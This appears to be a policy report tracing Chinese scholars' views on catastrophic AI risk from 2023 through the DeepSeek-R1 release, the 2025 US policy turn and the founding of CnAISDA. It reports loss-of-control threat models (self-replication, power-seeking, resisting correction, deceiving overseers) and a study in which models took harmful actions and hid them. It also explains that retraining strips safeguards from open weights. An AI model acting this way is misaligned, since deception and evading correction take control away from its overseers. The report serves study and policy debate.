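# Chinese Scholars on Catastrophic AI Risk after DeepSeek and the 2025 Turn in US Policy

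## Who the scholars are and what they said before 2025

Some Chinese researchers have warned publicly since about 2020 that advanced AI could end in catastrophe, meaning mass death, the breakdown of essential systems, or a permanent loss of human control. Computer scientists made the case first, and governance scholars (university and think-tank researchers who write on AI policy, international relations or security) took it up later. The governance scholars have never agreed on how much the risk matters. These scholars' opinions are worth following because officials ask for them. In *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, Sheehan (2024) of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank in Washington, wrote that company executives often dominate AI policy debates in the United States, while academics tend to fill the government's advisory bodies in China.

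Two events in 2025 gave these scholars reason to reconsider their views. On 20 January, the Hangzhou company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model (anyone can download, run and modify its trained parameters) that performed nearly as well as the best American systems. On 23 July, the White House published an AI Action Plan for winning what the Trump administration called a race.

It isn't obvious whether DeepSeek or the 2025 turn in US policy should have made Chinese scholars more or less concerned about catastrophic risk. China has just closed most of the gap with the United States, and people there may lose patience with warnings that sound like reasons to stop. But China also now has its own frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of the moment, and those systems could fail at home. American race framing, the habit of describing AI development as a contest that one state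 wins, might persuade a Chinese scholar that the real danger lies in American haste. To tell whether governance scholars afterwards gave catastrophic risk less weight, the same weight, or a different treatment, we need to know what they were saying in 2023 and 2024.

### The institutions and how close they are to government

Many of the scholars who recur in this report are at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) opened on 7 November 2018. Its founding chair, Fu Ying, joined the foreign ministry in 1978, served as an ambassador and later became a vice-chair of the Foreign Affairs Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, according to her CISS profile, *FU Ying*. The director, Da Wei, spent more than two decades at CICIR, a state think tank described below, according to his CISS profile, *DA Wei*. Tsinghua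 University credits him with "hundreds of policy papers" for the Chinese government. Xiao Qian, a deputy director, and the associate research fellows Dong Ting and Sun Chenghao write the most on AI at CISS. A deputy secretary of Tsinghua's Communist Party committee heads the center's management committee, according to the CISS staff list.

CISS also routinely reports to officials. Since October 2019 it has run a Track II dialogue (unofficial talks between experts) on AI and national security with the Brookings Institution. Fu Ying started it with John Allen, a retired American general. Xiao and Zhu (2024) write in *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI*, a CISS account of the talks, that the two think tanks invited official observers and sent summary reports to government departments. By January 2025 the group had met eleven times, according to Colin Kahl, who leads the American side and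 spoke alongside several of the Chinese participants at a public Brookings webinar, *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025).

Tsinghua's second institute, the Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG), was founded in April 2020. One of its stated aims is to provide "intellectual support" for China's part in global AI governance. Xue Lan, a specialist in science and technology policy, heads the institute, and Xiao Qian is a vice dean, so the two institutes overlap. Its academic committee is chaired by Andrew Yao, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award, the field's highest prize. Yao is China's most respected voice on extreme AI risk, and the role puts him in regular contact with the country's governance scholars.

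Xue holds more state posts than any other scholar in this report. I-AIIG's profile of him, *XUE Lan*, lists him as chair of the National Expert Committee on AI Governance, and the University of Hong Kong (HKU) introduced him at a 2026 conference as a Counsellor of the State Council, China's cabinet. Sheehan identified him as chair of the science ministry's advisory body that wrote a set of ethical norms in September 2021, including one that AI should always remain under human control. Xue is also a non-resident fellow at Brookings, and when he speaks abroad he is plausibly acting in several of these roles at once.

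Fudan University in Shanghai opened its Center for Global AI Innovative Governance (CGAIG) on 26 July 2025 at the World AI Conference, the city's big annual AI gathering, with strong support from the city government. The university's president leads the centre, according to Fudan University's *Fudan Just Launched the Global AI Governance Hub* (2025). Its deputy director is Cai Cuihong, a professor of international relations at Fudan's Center for American Studies, according to the introduction to her interview in Asia Experts Forum's *AI and New Geopolitics*. Because the centre has no record from 2023–2024, any comparison over time for Fudan has to rest on individuals such as Cai.

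Two state research bodies are closer to power than the universities. Foreign analysts usually describe the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR) as part of the Ministry of State Security, the civilian intelligence service. The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS) answers to the State Council, and its legal scholars led the drafting of a model AI law. Many ministry think tanks and municipal institutes rank below these two. Chinese institutions often publish together. Fifteen of them, including CICIR, a CASS institute and Fudan, jointly launched the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences' *Research Report on Global AI Governance* (2024). With so many names on a report, it is hard to tell whose view any sentence represents.

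### A word that translators have to guess at

Most of the vocabulary is easy to translate. Loss of control (失控, *shikong*) means an AI system acting outside human direction in ways people cannot stop or correct. Misuse means people deliberately using AI to do harm, for instance in cyberattacks or in making biological weapons. *Anquan* (安全) is harder to translate because it covers both "safety", the prevention of accidents, and "security", protection against attackers and threats to the state, so an English translator has to choose between two meanings that the Chinese writer did not separate.

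For years Chinese leaders called for AI that was *anquan* (which can mean safe or secure), reliable and controllable. Sheehan read this, from context, as a worry about national security and China's sovereign control over the technology, though an English reader could take it for a worry about rogue machines. China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, finalised an *anquan* standard for generative AI in February 2024. Zhou, Ng and Tse (2024) found that most of it concerns content, although a reader might file it under AI safety. Their survey, *The State of AI Safety in China*, was written for Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI risk. Under the standard, developers must, for example, test at least 4,000 samples of training data, of which 96 percent must comply with the rules. The standard briefly mentions deception, self-replication and help with biological or chemical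 weapons as "long-term" risks, but sets no concrete measures for them.

Context sometimes shows whether *anquan* means safety or security. In July 2024, after a meeting known as the Third Plenum, the Party leadership issued its five-yearly plan for economic and social policy, which called for a system to oversee AI *anquan*. Sheehan noticed that this clause came in a passage on public safety, after food, drugs and biosecurity, and that a separate section dealt with online content. He concluded that the drafters meant large-scale threats to the public, though he could not say which ones. Where context gives no answer, both Sheehan and the Concordia authors write "safety/security".

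### The warnings of 2023 and 2024

The baseline begins in October 2023, when Yao and Xue published a paper on extreme AI risks with Western scientists (discussed at the end of this section). On 31 October, the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), at which Chinese and foreign scientists sign joint statements, took place near Oxford. The signatories described AI safety as "a global public good" in their statement, which CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* reproduces. Yao and three other prominent Chinese computer scientists signed it, but Xue and Fu did not.

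The next day, 1 November, China signed the Bletchley Declaration at a British government summit on the risks of frontier AI. Wu Zhaohui, then a vice minister of science and technology, spoke there about keeping AI under human control and giving developing countries a stronger voice. Sheehan was cautious about treating the signature as a sign of sincere concern. The declaration placed no new requirements on anyone, and Chinese officials had long feared exclusion from international rule-making, so they had a reason to sign whether or not they were worried about the risks.

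The second IDAIS meeting, in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024, produced the strongest text of the period. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) opens with the claim that AI may pose "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes", from misuse and from loss of control. A red line is a capability or behaviour that states or developers agree must not be allowed, and the signatories proposed five:

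- No AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance.
- None should act to increase its own power and influence unduly.
- None should substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction.
- None should be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial loss or equivalent harm.
- None should be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it might cross any of the other lines.

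They also proposed that governments register AI models and training runs above certain thresholds of computing power or capability. Countries should make access to their markets conditional on compliance with global standards, which an international audit would check. Developers would have to show that their systems will not cross the lines, and would spend at least a third of their research budgets on safety.

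Fu Ying and Xue Lan both signed this time, among 24 experts by the count in the newsletter *AI Safety in China #13*. The other Chinese names on the Beijing statement, as listed at *International Dialogues on AI Safety* (IDAIS), are all computer scientists or business people. The same is true of the statement from Venice that September, which called for emergency-preparedness agreements between states and research into verifying safety claims. Within IDAIS, then, only two Chinese governance experts endorsed red lines on catastrophic AI before 2025, though both are very well placed. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), the organisers' account of the Beijing meeting, describes a second day with senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm" about the statement. Organisers tend to report such meetings favourably, and no official went on the record there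 with that enthusiasm.

The Chinese and US governments held talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, as Presidents Xi and Biden had agreed the previous November. They discussed areas of concern and their domestic approaches to AI risk, with particular attention to advanced systems. Expectations beforehand were modest. In *China-US AI meeting a good sign* (2024), an article in the state newspaper Global Times, a commentator saw little room for consensus while Washington was suppressing Chinese technology, and it was an American researcher who brought up red lines. A more concrete result came in November 2024, when the presidents endorsed human control over nuclear launch decisions. Kahl said the CISS–Brookings group had found agreement on this point in its own discussions.

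In September 2024 TC260 issued version 1.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which lists AI risks and countermeasures for each. It covers flaws in models and data as well as dangers in use, most of them familiar ones like leaks, fraud and bias. But it also lists the misuse of AI for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and the possibility that AI will one day acquire resources, copy itself and try to take control from humans. Chinese scholars who wanted to discuss loss of control could now cite an official document.

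Zhou, Ng and Tse devoted a chapter of their May 2024 report to how far such ideas had spread among experts, and described the group behind the red lines as "small but influential". Two leading computer scientists had taken the subject to political audiences. Gao Wen, who once briefed Xi and other top leaders on AI, wrote in Party newspapers that artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system that matches or exceeds people across most mental work) could lead to human extinction. Zhu Songchun raised loss of control in a speech to delegates of China's national political advisory body. On biosecurity, Zhang Weiwen, who directs a biosafety centre at Tianjin University, called in October 2023 for training people to manage the risks of AI combined with synthetic biology, and in January 2024 a researcher at the State Council's own think tank wrote about biological dangers from language models. Zhou,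 Ng and Tse called these biosecurity discussions "nascent". They also counted eight China–Western dialogues devoted to AI since 2022, only two of which focused mainly on frontier safety.

### Scholars with other priorities

The CISS–Brookings dialogue was mostly about weapons. Xiao and Zhu wrote in April 2024 that scholars on both sides generally considered the governance of AI-enabled weapons "paramount". The participants worked on how such weapons identify targets and what a commander might do with a language model's advice. They agreed on definitions for 25 terms but not on how to distinguish "autonomy" from "intelligence". A machine's misreading could conceivably lead two nuclear powers into war, but that catastrophe would not involve an AI that seeks power on its own account. Xiao and Zhu suggested that future dialogues assess the security risks of large models, among other research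 topics.

Sun Chenghao took a cooler view of the extinction debate. Just after the Geneva talks, Xu and Sun (2024) argued in *More Voices Would Help AI Dialogue* for bringing more scientists and companies into US–China discussions, partly because academics tend to stick to technical matters "rather than discussing existential risks with an alarmist attitude". Their examples of problems for joint research were algorithmic bias and deepfakes. They seem to have thought that talk of doom was unproductive, but they did not deny that extreme risks exist, and they welcomed talks on the safety of advanced systems.

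Many others put development first. Scholars and policy advisers often repeat an old Party phrase that Sheehan translated as "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security". Two groups of legal scholars produced expert drafts of a national AI law, one led from CASS and the other by Zhang Linghan, a professor at China University of Political Science and Law and a member of the UN's advisory body on AI. Zhou, Ng and Tse judged that both drafts centred on promoting the industry. Across the two drafts, they found closer oversight of large models, a clause on aligning AGI with human values, tax credits for safety work and relief from liability for open-source developers.

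The Brookings webinar on 10 January 2025 also covered whether AGI is coming. It took place ten days before DeepSeek released R1, so it is a very late record of opinion before the release. The moderator, Ryan Hass, said his Chinese colleagues had seemed more sceptical than the Americans. Lu Chuanying, of the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, agreed, saying he did not believe the current technical path would lead to AGI because the systems he used were good at little beyond producing text and images. Dong Ting said that Chinese firms concentrate on applications partly because their investors want quick returns. She added that many experts doubt language models are the only road to AGI, but that many nonetheless expect a breakthrough within about five years. Xiao Qian said that some Chinese scientists firmly believe AGI is near and that the debate in China is "very fierce".

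Despite his doubts, Lu still cared about safety. He told the same audience that AI safety was a promising subject for diplomacy because it was more technical than the disputes over state behaviour in cyberspace, and that "none of us want the AI out of control". Gao Wen co-wrote a paper in 2021 arguing that an AGI able to improve itself would end in catastrophe by default, and in late 2023 he wrote of extinction. Yet at the World AI Conference in July 2024, where Yao argued for an urgent shift of research towards safety, Gao described AGI as a distant possibility. This does not necessarily contradict his earlier warnings, because how soon AGI might arrive and how much harm it would do are separate judgements.

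### How far to trust public statements

Chinese scholars speak under political constraint. They work for public universities and state academies under Party supervision, and openly disagreeing with the leadership can end their careers. Their statements are still informative, some more than others. In October 2023 Xi announced a Global AI Governance Initiative that included the principle of keeping AI under human control. From then on any scholar could repeat the principle without risk, so repeating it is rather weak evidence of what a scholar privately believes. A specific demand that officials had not already made, such as registering large training runs, is stronger evidence. Silence is hard to interpret. Scholars seem to have real room to disagree about when AGI will arrive, judging by the webinar, where Lu took care to say that he was giving only his personal understanding.

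A signature on a joint statement is weaker evidence of what a person thinks than their own words. Two of the Chinese signatories in Beijing, Zhang Ya-Qin and Zhang Hongjiang, signed the demand that developers spend at least a third of their research budgets on safety. Speaking for themselves, they and the investor Kai-Fu Lee backed minimums of between 10 and 20 percent of staff or funding, according to Zhou, Ng and Tse. The signatories were probably sincere, since people sign a compromise because they agree with its direction.

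Foreign readers also depend on someone else's choice of what to translate. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) is a collection of Chinese statements of concern compiled by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that regards superintelligence as a mortal danger. It quotes the computer scientist Zeng Yi saying that a superintelligence "will see humans as humans see ants". Zeng did say this, and he has said similar things for years, but someone who read only that collection would not come across Lu Chuanying. The Concordia survey is broader and more careful, but its scope excludes military AI, which was what CISS worked on most. The survey also discloses that Concordia advises on AI safety policy in China and takes consulting fees from companies.

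The scholars' English-language articles have their own slant, since an op-ed for an American audience is partly diplomacy. On Think Tanks, a directory of research institutes, says one of CISS's aims is to improve understanding abroad of "China’s ideas and policies". The obvious way to check for this slant is to compare the English articles with Chinese-language journal articles, which are written for colleagues and officials at home.

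### Three outcomes and five questions

With evidence like this, it helps to define in advance what would count as a change. The emphasis on extreme risks *weakened* if scholars mentioned them less often or ranked them lower against other concerns. It *held* if their claims and proposed remedies stayed the same. It *changed form* if they still treated the risk as serious but described a different type, cause or remedy. If a scholar shifted from extinction to cyberattacks but also placed cyberattacks below economic growth, that should count as weakening, because the ranking fell.

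Counting mentions of "loss of control" would not be enough to tell these apart. Five questions do better, and one can put them to any text:

1. Which harm does the author have in mind?
2. How likely or how urgent is it?
3. What would cause it?
4. What is the remedy?
5. Who must act?

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) contains about the strongest claims that any Chinese governance scholar had endorsed. It dates from October 2023, and *Science* published the final version on 20 May 2024. Its 25 authors include two Chinese governance scholars, Xue Lan (listed as Lan Xue, with I-AIIG as his affiliation) and Gao Qiqi of East China University of Political Science and Law. The group calls it a "consensus paper", so no single sentence should be attributed to Xue in particular.

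The harms the paper described included large-scale social damage, malicious use, and an irreversible loss of human control. The most extreme was "the marginalization or extinction of humanity". The paper gave no probability for these outcomes, but it urged readers to take seriously the possibility that AI will outperform people in many critical domains within this decade or the next. It argued that preparation was already late, and that while climate change took decades to confront, for AI "decades could be too long".

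They described both technical and social causes. Developers train AI systems with reward signals that capture only part of what they want, and with data that cannot cover every situation, so a system may end up pursuing a goal nobody intended. If it is capable enough, it could then win people's trust, acquire money, copy itself across servers and resist correction. The social cause is competition. Companies, governments and militaries that keep humans checking every decision may lose to rivals that don't, so control can pass to machines even if no machine tries to take it. They blamed no country for this, and named China, the United States, the European Union and Britain together as powers that had taken first steps.

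They wanted at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use, and rules that tighten automatically when AI reaches set levels of capability. Developers would have to demonstrate that their systems are safe, as aircraft makers do. Governments should be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable systems, and even to halt it. Technology companies and public funders would have to pay for the research, while national regulators would have to write and enforce the rules and negotiate with one another to restrain the AI race.

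Xiao and Zhu's article, from the same spring as the *Science* version, differs sharply from it. Xiao and Zhu were concerned with military escalation and the loss of strategic stability, which they treated as a present problem that did not depend on any forecast about AGI. They attributed it to low trust and fierce competition between two armed powers, made worse by terms that each side understands differently. They called for the two governments to adopt confidence-building measures and a shared vocabulary, with think tanks doing the preparatory work. Xiao already held these priorities in April 2024. If she had written the same article in 2026, a reader who knew only the *Science* paper might have wrongly concluded that Chinese scholars had dropped extinction for arms control after DeepSeek. It is therefore safest to compare earlier and later work by the same person, written for the same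 kind of reader.

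## After DeepSeek-R1: January to June 2025

DeepSeek released R1 on the day Donald Trump took office. R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in written steps before it answers. In *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) put it level with recent American reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1. The release made it harder for people worried about an AI catastrophe to keep assuming that an American company would build the dangerous system. R1 was also open-weight, so anyone could run it without DeepSeek's knowledge. Eight days after the release, Singer (2025) warned in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* that the risk of a Chinese model powerful enough to cause global harm was growing along with Chinese capabilities.

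One could expect DeepSeek's success to make Chinese scholars less cautious, since China now had a chance to lead in AI. The political mood also suggested this, as DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, soon met Premier Li Qiang and Xi Jinping.

The opposite prediction was that they would become more cautious, because the hazard was now also domestic. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) argued that poorly understood risks could arise first in a Chinese laboratory. They added that Chinese leaders had a political reason to care, because China's internet controls keep most citizens away from foreign chatbots, which makes a homegrown system more likely to cause the leadership trouble.

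### The first moves in Washington and Beijing

Besides R1, Chinese scholars had to react to a change in US policy that winter. Within hours of taking office, Trump rescinded the 2023 executive order that underpinned much of the Biden administration's AI policy. On 23 January he signed Executive Order 14179, which directed agencies to remove policies that hindered American AI dominance and to write an action plan within 180 days. He also called DeepSeek a "wake-up call". At the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February, Vice President JD Vance said that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". China and some sixty other parties signed the summit's final statement, but the United States and Britain did not.

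Beijing's public line was different. Asked about AI at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 21 January, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang answered that a driver does not feel safe pressing the accelerator without knowing that the brake works, according to the Chinese Consulate General in Mumbai's *Ding Xuexiang on Enabling AI and Other Scientific and Technological Innovation* (2025). He said that China would not engage in "excessive international competition", and that disorderly competition between countries over AI would become a "gray rhino", a Chinese policy term for a highly probable but neglected threat. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) notes that senior officials rarely use the label, and that in finance its use has accompanied concrete government action.

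Ding spoke one day after R1 came out, so his answer is very unlikely to have been a considered response to it. But he was one of China's seven most senior leaders, so in February scholars could safely repeat his warning about rivalry.

### Fu Ying in Paris

Fu Ying spoke on 10 February at a Paris summit side event hosted by the Tony Blair Institute. Her fellow panellists were Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who led the 2023 paper on extreme risks, and Alondra Nelson, who had advised President Biden on AI. Zhao reported in *China, US should fight rogue AI risks together* that Fu said China and the United States can always find a way to control the machine if they work together, but that if they can't get along, "the probability of the machine winning will be high". She thought the prospects for cooperation were poor.

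In her South China Morning Post op-ed that week, *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference*, Fu (2025) divided Chinese concern about AI safety into two levels. The first is risk in applications that China already uses widely, for example in finance and healthcare, and the second is future risk, which she tied to international cooperation. She then proposed geopolitical interference as a third level, because American efforts to block China's technology had, in her words, poisoned the atmosphere just when the science was moving fastest. She gave no date or probability for a loss of control.

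Her most alarming sentence dated from 2019, when, by her own account, she told Henry Kissinger and Eric Schmidt in Beijing that if countries stay at odds and turn advanced AI on one another, "the machines are more likely to gain the upper hand". Her view of the harm and her remedy were therefore unchanged from the baseline, but her account of the cause changed somewhat. In 2019 she set a condition for both China and the United States to meet, and in 2025 she blamed the United States for the failure to meet it.

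The published versions give little support to the suspicion that Fu saves this kind of talk for foreigners, since her Chinese readers did not get a milder version. Her op-ed, written for an English-speaking audience, says China "pays close attention" to the risks of generative AI. Tsinghua CISS's *傅莹在巴黎AI行动峰会期间谈AI安全与治理* (2025), her center's account of the Paris remarks, instead refers to AGI, the more far-reaching worry, in both its Chinese and English texts. An editor at the newspaper may have preferred "generative AI" as the more familiar term.

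She was plainly also doing diplomacy. The same month, she told French media that "you do not hear the Chinese side defining the relationship as a competition", in an interview carried by China Daily (2025). In April, the Party leadership made that claim harder to maintain.

### The argument over open weights

In Paris, Fu also defended DeepSeek's open release of R1. She wrote that open-source AI, which usually means open-weight models, carries risks but in practice lets people find safety vulnerabilities sooner and fix them promptly. She found the opacity of some large companies' models more worrying. Bengio objected on the panel that bad actors could misuse open models but, by Fu's account, also acknowledged that openness makes potential problems easier to identify.

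The case against open weights starts with the fact that users can remove a model's safeguards. Developers teach a model to refuse dangerous requests mainly through extra training, which adjusts the same parameters they later publish. Anyone with a copy can remove most of the refusals by training it again on a fairly small set of examples in which the model complies. A company that runs a model on its own computers can also watch for misuse, block users or withdraw the model, but once the weights are public, it can do none of this to copies that other people run.

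Fu's argument works well for ordinary open-source software, where many people look for bugs and users install the fixes because the bugs hurt them. Someone who wants help making a pathogen has no reason to replace a model with broken safeguards with one whose safeguards work, so finding the flaw quickly does little good if the old copies are still around. DeepSeek later reported in *Nature* that open models, including R1, were particularly vulnerable to attempts to bypass their safeguards, according to a summary in Longterm Wiki's *DeepSeek Warns of Jailbreak Risks in Open-Source AI Models*.

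Her argument is better on loss of control. Outside researchers can examine the inner workings of an open model for signs of deception, which they mostly can't do with a closed one. Openness therefore probably helps scientists understand how a model might escape human direction, but it also makes deliberate misuse harder to prevent. Which effect matters more depends on how capable the model is. For a model that can't tell a novice much about weapons, the research benefit could easily outweigh the added danger. The same release policy gets worse as models improve, and Fu did not say at what level of capability, if any, a developer should stop publishing weights.

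Chinese experts also had reasons to like open weights that were unrelated to safety. In *Thoughts on AI innovation and open source development*, Wu (2025), a computer scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, praised DeepSeek for weakening the monopoly over high-end computing power through low-cost training, and for letting every industry run its own copies. When a release policy serves the national interest this well, its claimed safety benefits should be examined more closely, as should the safety reasons American companies give for keeping their models closed. The dispute was still going on in September 2026, when Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* published an essay on whether it is safe for China to release its best models openly.

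### What other scholars made of DeepSeek

Much of the Chinese expert comment on DeepSeek concerned problems short of catastrophe. Qiu Zeqi, who directs a digital governance centre at Peking University, said in China Securities Journal's *人工智能加速普及* (2025) that the core problem was how to supply data, use it well and protect intellectual property. In the same article, Zhang Zheng, of Tsinghua's journalism school, warned that people would come to depend on AI too much. Tan Yinliang, a professor at the Shanghai business school CEIBS, said in the school's *人工智能大爆发后的监管命题* that the risks that most needed regulating were deepfakes and threats to privacy and public infrastructure.

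The legal scholars Zong and Luo (2026) argued in *Governance of New Type of Data Security Risks*, submitted in March 2025, that features of R1's design, such as its heavy use of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), change how data can leak, become skewed or resist deletion. Wang (2025), in *AI 时代的技术突破与风险反思*, treated DeepSeek as both a mass education in AI and a geopolitical event. Wong, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, wrote in *DeepSeek success shouldn’t be seen as a win for China* that AI advances should not be judged as wins or losses for China or the United States, because scientists in both countries had so much to gain from sharing research.

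None of these scholars had signed the 2024 red lines, so their interest in data and deepfakes doesn't show that success had made Chinese scholars less cautious. DeepSeek gave a much larger group of people a reason to write about AI, and most of them wrote about the problems of their own fields. Catastrophic risk may well have taken up a smaller share of the Chinese discussion that spring even if nobody had become less worried about it.

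Those who had warned about catastrophic AI risk before DeepSeek-R1 mostly kept doing so. At the Boao Forum, an annual conference in Hainan, the computer scientist Zhang Ya-Qin praised DeepSeek as a major Chinese contribution to the world. According to Huanqiu's *博鳌关键词之“AI治理”* (2025), he also said that AI agents, which plan and act on their own, follow paths people can't control, and he called for red lines such as a ban on self-replication. A year earlier, he had signed a statement in Beijing that included the same ban. Zeng Yi, speaking in the same session, said that making large models safer does not noticeably reduce their ability to solve problems. If that is right, a country trying to catch up has less reason to neglect safety.

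In March, Xu Wei of Tsinghua and colleagues published *Nuclear Deployed*, which tested 12 language models through 14,400 simulated decisions in settings such as war and pandemics. Concordia AI reported that many of the models chose harmful actions on their own and then tried to cover them up. Models with stronger reasoning, which was R1's strength, were often worse. In June, a South China Morning Post article that MIRI cites reported another Chinese expert's warning of "existential risks" once large models begin to deceive.

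Neither prediction fits these scholars well. Zhang was pleased about DeepSeek and still wanted his red line, and Fu repeated her warning from 2019. But they didn't say that they were more worried because China now had a frontier model of its own. In her op-ed, Fu said the more troubling opacity was in large companies' models, and she presented Chinese openness as a safeguard. It was Singer and colleagues at an American think tank who explicitly argued that a disaster might begin in a Chinese laboratory. The Chinese scholars' silence on this point may only show that they were careful. Xi had just received DeepSeek's chief executive, and naming the company as a possible source of catastrophe would have taken courage.

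### How CnAISDA came about

The worried group's main achievement in these months was the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which calls itself China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes that Britain and the United States announced in November 2023. Singer and colleagues trace the idea to a panel at a Beijing conference in June 2024, where several Chinese speakers were enthusiastic about having a Chinese institute. Rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai then set up bodies that they hoped would fill the role. In September Zeng Yi showed a slide at the United Nations naming a Chinese research network, but months passed without an official announcement.

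The delay may have kept China out of the international network that the safety institutes formally launched in San Francisco in November 2024, with ten members. Individual Chinese experts joined some of the meetings. On 6 February 2025 DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, published *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?*, which left open whether China had been slow or the organisers had wanted to keep it out. At the time, CnAISDA was little more than an English-language website with broken links, ten named "experts" and no director.

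The formal launch followed on 11 February, at a Paris side event co-hosted by Tsinghua's I-AIIG and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute. Xue Lan introduced the association and Andrew Yao gave the keynote. Its eight founding members are Tsinghua, Peking University, the Institute of Automation at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the Beijing Academy of AI, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, and two think tanks under the industry ministry. The association uses Tsinghua's address and phone number. Fu Ying became its public champion, although the website did not list her. She said in Paris that a network lets everyone take part, which a single institute would not. Singer and colleagues give a different reason, that a network spared the government from having to choose a winner.

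CnAISDA mainly represents China in talks with foreign institutes, and it also advises the government. It doesn't test models itself, though some of its members do. Singer and colleagues could find no separate staff, research team or budget at CnAISDA, whereas Britain's institute started with £50 million a year and had more than 100 staff. CnAISDA's name also varies with the audience, with "safety" first in English and "development" first in Chinese.

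At the launch, the founders circulated a document with six proposals, some of them strong. They asked scientists and governments to agree on red lines and set early-warning thresholds for systems that may pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans". The Chinese version includes early warning and existential risk but has no word for "thresholds", so the English version reads as a firmer commitment. The founders also called for a global ability to curb the spread and operation of dangerous models, but it is hard to see how anyone could do that once a model's weights are public. Fu was defending open release in the same city that week, and neither she nor the founders' document explained how to reconcile open release with curbing dangerous models.

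### Conviction or diplomacy

Drawing on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents, Singer and colleagues conclude that the experts behind CnAISDA "appear genuinely concerned about catastrophic AI risks", while the government backed it mainly because it wanted a place in international discussions. The strongest public evidence of the founders' concern is what they said and did before the association existed. Yao told a Shanghai audience in July 2024 that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated", and Fu led work in 2019 on a set of AI principles that included controllability.

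Alex Colville of the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and official language, thinks Western researchers are too ready to believe that China shares their idea of AI safety. He cites standards that China's internet regulator released in March 2025. One requires developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it monthly, and its list of 31 risks begins with violations of "core socialist values". Ten of the 17 companies that had signed a Chinese pledge on AI safety in December 2024 helped to draft the standards. When Colville asked DeepSeek's and Zhipu's chatbots to recommend Uyghur cultural exchange programmes, they named none and praised government policy. He concludes that *anquan* in such documents puts the Party's political security first.

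Colville is right about the standards, and right that signing a document that uses the word *anquan* shows little about whether a company fears catastrophe. His interpretation fits the founders' document less well. One of its proposals covers disinformation and public opinion, and a censor could have written it. But the proposal on existential risk is a separate item, and content filtering would not address it. Colville doesn't discuss CnAISDA or its founders, and he accepts that scientists are right to seek dialogue on catastrophic risks. He also notes that two scientists who contributed to the standards had written a paper on international AI safety with Singer and Sheehan. He takes this as a sign of what the Party means by safety, but it equally shows that the same experts can work on censorship rules and on catastrophic risk.

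Another doubt is whether CnAISDA can influence anything. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, from later in 2025, described it as more an engagement platform than the supervision system the Party had called for in 2024. It still had no staff, budget or Chinese-language website of its own. In July CnAISDA had sponsored a renewal of the companies' safety pledge, but DeepSeek, which signed the first version, did not sign the second. More encouragingly for the founders, an official from the National Development and Reform Commission, the powerful economic planning ministry, had publicly confirmed the government's support. The article draws largely on the Carnegie study and has the same writers, so it isn't independent confirmation, but it does show that people who believe the founders are sincere can still doubt their power. Tsinghua I-AIIG reported that CnAISDA promised at a later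 workshop to continue research on testing frontier models, which would at least give it some technical work.

The founders' conviction seems real. The strongest reason to think so, which Singer and colleagues mention only in passing, is that new safety institutes had turned away from catastrophic risk by early 2025. When France and India announced theirs in January, neither discussed the possibility that advanced AI might be difficult to control. A Chinese group that only wanted to be accepted by the other institutes could have left existential risk out too. The founders included it, going further than the official slogans about safe and controllable AI. The government's conviction is more doubtful. Supporting an association with no money and no power over any developer commits the government to little, and a state that feared an imminent disaster would presumably have given the association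 some of both.

### The Politburo session of April 2025

On 25 April the Politburo, the Party's top two dozen officials, held its first study session on AI since 2018. The state news agency's summary, Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), is mostly about self-reliance, chips and using AI in industry. Xi spoke of the need to "win superiority in the field of AI", two months after Fu had told the French that China did not talk about competition. Xi also said that AI brings "unprecedented risks and challenges", and called for systems of technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response.

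Specialists interpreted this very differently in DigiChina's *Forum*. Singer thought it was Xi's most direct acknowledgement of AI safety concerns so far, and a sign that CnAISDA was gaining influence. Helen Toner of Georgetown University was struck by how little had changed. The summary did not mention large language models, agents or AGI, and the invited lecturer, Zheng Nanning, was an older machine-learning researcher who specialised in computer vision. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI noted that the word "unprecedented" was new and that a whole paragraph on safety was unusual, but Xi named no specific risk, and they thought the speech "amplifies rather than redirects" existing policy.

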